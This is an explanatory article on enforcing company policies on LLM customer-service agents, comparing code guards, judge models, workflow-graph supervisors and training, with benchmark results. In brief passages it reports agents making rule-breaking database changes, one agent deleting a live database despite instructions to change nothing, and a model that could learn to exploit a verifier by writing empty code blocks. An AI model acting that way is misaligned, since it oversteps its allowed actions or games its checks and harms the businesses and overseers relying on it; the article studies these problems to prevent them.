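The last row shows that guards can do harm. Zwerdling and colleagues tested only requests that the agent should fully or partly refuse, so their test could hardly penalise a guard for blocking too much. In the rerun on all 50 tasks, success on forbidden requests rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, but success on permitted changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%.

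In the test by Zwerdling and colleagues, repeating the policy in the prompt helped much less than adding guards. Without guards, the agent solved 5 of the 22 tasks in all ten attempts. It solved 6 when the researchers repeated the policy before every action, and 11 with guards.

Yu and colleagues also measured how often the agent's changes to the database broke a rule. With guards, the rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. The starting rates assume a strict reading of one rule, that each change needs its own "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the starting rates are 36.8% and 13.6%. The guarded airline agent also made a third as many changes but completed slightly more tasks, so most of the blocked changes were evidently unnecessary. Retail success went from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be chance.

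Guards take almost no time to run. Yu and colleagues' guards took about three microseconds per decision, and extracting the airline rules took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a leading commercial model. A judge model that read the conversation before every change, as in the *PolicyGuard* system, had about the same success rate but made conversations take 74% longer.

In the first four rows of the table, guards were added while the policy stayed in the prompt, so the results don't show whether deleting the coded rules from the prompt would help the model follow the rest. Deleting them would also mean that the assistant learns of a rule only when a guard blocks an action, perhaps after it has promised the customer a refund to the wrong card.

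### Why a longer policy need not weaken a guard

The refund guard compares the same two pieces of data whether the policy has six rules or 600, so adding rules doesn't make it less accurate. Guards on other functions don't run when the refund function is called.

Guards on the same function can still add up to more wrong blocks, but a guard, unlike a model, always gives the same answer when it receives the same facts, whether that answer is right or wrong. When Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the reference solutions, their guard on cancellations was right in all 161 blocks, while their guard on baggage was right in only 2 of 42. A company therefore has to test each guard separately, since an average would hide a faulty one.

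A correct block doesn't guarantee a correct outcome either. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. Removing the passenger-number guard from a set of five raised the success rate by 4 points, although all nine of its blocks had been correct. The increase may be due to chance, or the agent may have recovered badly after being blocked.

Guards can also block one another. Suppose one of the shop's guards requires an identity check before the assistant opens an order, and another requires the assistant to open the order before checking identity. Each rule could work alone, but together they stop every refund. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and their checks didn't detect the problem. The guards for a long policy therefore need to be tested together.

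### Errors in translation

The number of rules matters more when someone turns the policy into code. Yu and colleagues' model proposed 79 airline rules, many of them duplicates, and 37% had a defect that would have stopped them from working properly, compared with 13% of the retail rules. One retail rule required the customer to be authenticated at the start of the conversation. The model's version blocked every function until authentication was complete, including the two that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

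Simple checks against the list of available functions found these defects. In a separate run without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. *LEANGUARD* writes its rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so developers can prove properties of the same code that guards the functions. But such a proof doesn't show that a rule means the same as the original sentence.

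For example, one phone company's policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model reversed this, producing a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the guard on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful cases. The shop could likewise test its guards on past refunds before switching them on.

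A lost exception is harder to catch. Under the airline's policy, basic economy passengers can't modify their flights but can change cabin. The compiled guard blocked both changes. The researchers' hand-written rule had the same fault, so comparing the two didn't reveal it.

The model can also leave out a rule. For the retailer, 21 of the 40 violations that got past the guards involved two rules missing from the compiled set. One of them, the rule the shop most wants to enforce, governs which payment methods may receive a refund.

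A longer policy makes such errors more likely. Zwerdling and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o matched passages of the policy to functions, using F1, a score that combines the share of relevant passages found with the share of selected passages that are relevant. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the original policy and between 0.65 and 0.73 when the researchers added irrelevant rules. Adding rules can therefore also reduce accuracy when the policy is translated into code, but an employee can correct those mistakes before they affect a customer.

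The policies in these tests are only a few pages long. For handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, Panavas and colleagues say that leaving the policy in the prompt is the only option companies can currently deploy. That claim is probably too strong for individual rules, since a company can code the approval limit for refunds without coding the rest of its handbook.

### Facts from a model, decisions from logic

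The refund guard works because the order record contains the payment method. Other rules depend on facts expressed in ordinary language, such as whether a customer is describing a fault or a change of mind. A second design has a model extract those facts and leaves the decision to code. Fujitsu researchers built such a system for reviewing contracts. It is called *PolicyGuard* but is unrelated to the judge model of the same name.

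One of its rules concerns confidential information disclosed orally. If the contract requires written confirmation, the deadline must be no more than ten days. The system splits this rule into three questions: whether the contract covers oral disclosures, whether it requires written confirmation, and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A model answers each question from the relevant clauses, and a logic program combines the answers, so the model never has to judge whether the contract as a whole complies. A contract that requires written confirmation but allows 30 days for it fails.

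The test applied 95 of one company's guidelines to each of five real confidentiality agreements, which gives 475 decisions. The company's legal team supplied or verified the correct answers.

| Method (GPT-4.1) | Accuracy | F1 for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Mark everything as compliant | 86.5% | none |
| Guideline and contract in a prompt | 75.8% | 42.2 |
| *PolicyGuard* | 93.4% | 73.7 |

The prompted model flagged so many acceptable clauses that it was less accurate than a system that never reports a violation. PolicyGuard was also more consistent. It got 92.1% of the decisions right in all ten runs, compared with 69.1% for the prompted model.

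Nearly half of the improvement came from clearer rules. In a further test, adding a more explicit version of each guideline to the prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, and splitting the decision into questions and logic raised it to 93.4%. A company could get the first gain just by rewriting vague clauses.

The logic may also matter less for newer models. On a smaller set of 160 decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% using the original guidelines, while PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.1%, a difference of about three decisions.

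The logic can't correct a wrong answer to one of its questions. Depending on the contract, PolicyGuard found between 66% and 96% of the violations, and between 48% and 84% of its flags were right. PolicyGuard also needs several answers for each rule, and someone has to build and check the rules. For the shop, a model could decide whether the customer is describing a faulty kettle, and code could then apply the two-year limit. The date calculation would be reliable, but the refund would still depend on the model's reading of the complaint.

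### Telling the agent what to do next

*PolicyGuide* is designed to supply the steps that an agent leaves out, whereas guards and contract checks look for errors. A model first turns the policy into a workflow graph, a map of steps and branches. In the shop's graph, the assistant would identify the customer, find the order, check the return window, take a separate branch for faulty goods, confirm the amount and send the refund.

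Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation, looks for the first step in the graph that the agent hasn't completed, and prompts the agent to do it. Code stores the position in the graph, so the second model doesn't have to work it out from scratch.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on all three areas of τ²-bench, with four attempts at each task.

| Area | Tasks | One attempt, policy in prompt | One attempt, *PolicyGuide* | All four attempts, policy in prompt | All four attempts, *PolicyGuide* |
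|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 77.5% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 80.0% | 80.9% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 114 | 38.4% | 86.6% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The phone company's policy benefits most because its steps have to happen in a set order. An agent diagnoses a fault, asks the customer to change a setting, and then checks whether the change worked. The researchers counted 27 of the company's 50 rules as dependent on order, compared with 2 of the airline's 43 and 1 of the retailer's 28. The retailer's gain could be due to chance.

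However, the phone company baseline is suspiciously low. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on these tasks, so the agent's settings or the simulated customer must have differed greatly. A better-configured agent might gain far less from PolicyGuide.

Both the graph and the second model seem to matter. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the agent's own prompt, with no second model, lowered the share of tasks completed in all four attempts from 57.5% to 35.0%. A better-organised prompt therefore did not replace tracking progress outside the agent. On 40 phone company tasks, a second model reached 67.5% with the graph and 35.0% when it worked from the policy text.

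PolicyGuide adds $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each conversation and makes it take more than five times as long. At the retail rate of $0.34, the shop would pay about an extra $340 a day for 1,000 requests.

PolicyGuide also enforces less than a guard does. It stops the first change to the database that the current step doesn't allow, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. Because the second model reads the policy, the graph and the conversation together, its own accuracy could fall as the policy grows. The shop would still need a guard on the payment rule.

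### What code leaves out

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, separates strict policies from fuzzy ones. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but a ban on hateful speech needs a model, which will sometimes fail to enforce it. The shop's rules on politeness and complete explanations are fuzzy, so the assistant or a judge model has to handle them. Baracaldo mainly warns against asking a model to obey a rule that code could enforce. In one incident, an agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

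Many business rules fall between the two. PolicyGuide counts 28 retail rules, none of which can be checked from the details of a function call alone. Half need only a database lookup, which a guard can perform. The rest depend at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the customer has agreed to the refund amount. The judge-based *PolicyGuard* paper criticises one system for recognising such facts by searching for listed keywords, which fails when customers word things differently. Having a model read the conversation instead reintroduces the model errors that checking rules in code was meant to avoid.

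A guard also can't make the assistant act. It can stop a refund to the wrong card, but if the assistant wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, the guard has no function call to block. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The shop could catch some of these missed refunds with a daily program that lists accepted returns that haven't been refunded.

Someone also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. In Yu and colleagues' system, a requirement blocks the action until the fact is available, while a ban lets the action through. Reddy and colleagues allow the action if the guard crashes. For refunds, the shop would do better to block the payment and call an employee.

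Enforcing rules in code adds work to each policy change. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60 and updates only the prompt, the assistant will promise refunds that the guard then blocks. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, a component for building AI agents that uses the method of Zwerdling and colleagues, can either generate guard code from the policy or reuse saved code, so staff have to remember to regenerate the code after an edit. Yu and colleagues store the original sentence with each compiled rule, which makes it easier to find the guards that an edit affects. Recompiling takes little effort, but staff still need time to test the new guards.

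### Training on prompts with many rules

Training can make a model better at following rules in general. Developers collect several responses to prompts that contain many rules and score them with verifiers or judge models that answer a list of questions (a *rubric*). They then adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

How developers score responses during training affects what the model learns. Suppose a model follows each of 20 rules 80% of the time and failures are independent. Only about 1% of its responses follow all 20, so rewarding only complete success would give the model very few rewarded responses to learn from. Rewarding the share of rules followed solves this problem, but a response that breaks only the payment rule then gets 95% of the full reward. Developers can give important rules more weight, much as *CFBench* does.

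Training can also teach a model to exploit scoring errors. Vasileva's verifier for code blocks accepted empty ones, so a model trained with it could learn to write empty blocks.

Better training doesn't stop the per-rule accuracies from multiplying either. If it raised the assistant's accuracy on each rule from 99% to 99.5%, the assistant would follow all six rules on the shoes 97.0% of the time. That is a useful gain over 94.1%, but some errors would remain, whereas a correct guard ensures that the single rule it enforces is always followed.

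### Training one policy into a model

A company could also train a model on its own policy, so that the text need not be in the prompt. Liu and colleagues call this *internalization*. The goal is for the model to give equivalent answers with and without the policy text:

answer(request, full policy) ≈ answer(request, policy identifier)

The identifier is a short label, such as "Policy-1356X", for one version of the policy. During training, the model learns to associate the label with the rules. After training, a search system or router picks the right label for each request and adds it to the prompt. Choosing between whole policies should be easier to get right than searching for individual clauses.

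The shop would save little money this way, because caching already makes its policy cheap to read. A 50,000-token policy costs $15 per 1,000 model calls at the same cached price, so the saving matters more to a company with a long policy and heavy traffic. *PolicyGuide* also points out that companies often can't train the large commercial models they use. An earlier method trained a model on answers that complied with company guidelines, but Zwerdling and colleagues consider it better suited to systems that answer questions than to agents that change records.

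The main difficulty with training rules into a model is changing them later. If the return window goes from 30 days to 60, the trained model still has the old limit in its parameters. The shop can retrain it under a new label, or put the change in the prompt and rely on the model to follow the prompt over its training. A new label keeps the two versions apart, but the model can't use it until retraining is complete. If a guard in code enforces the limit, the shop changes one number and reruns the tests.
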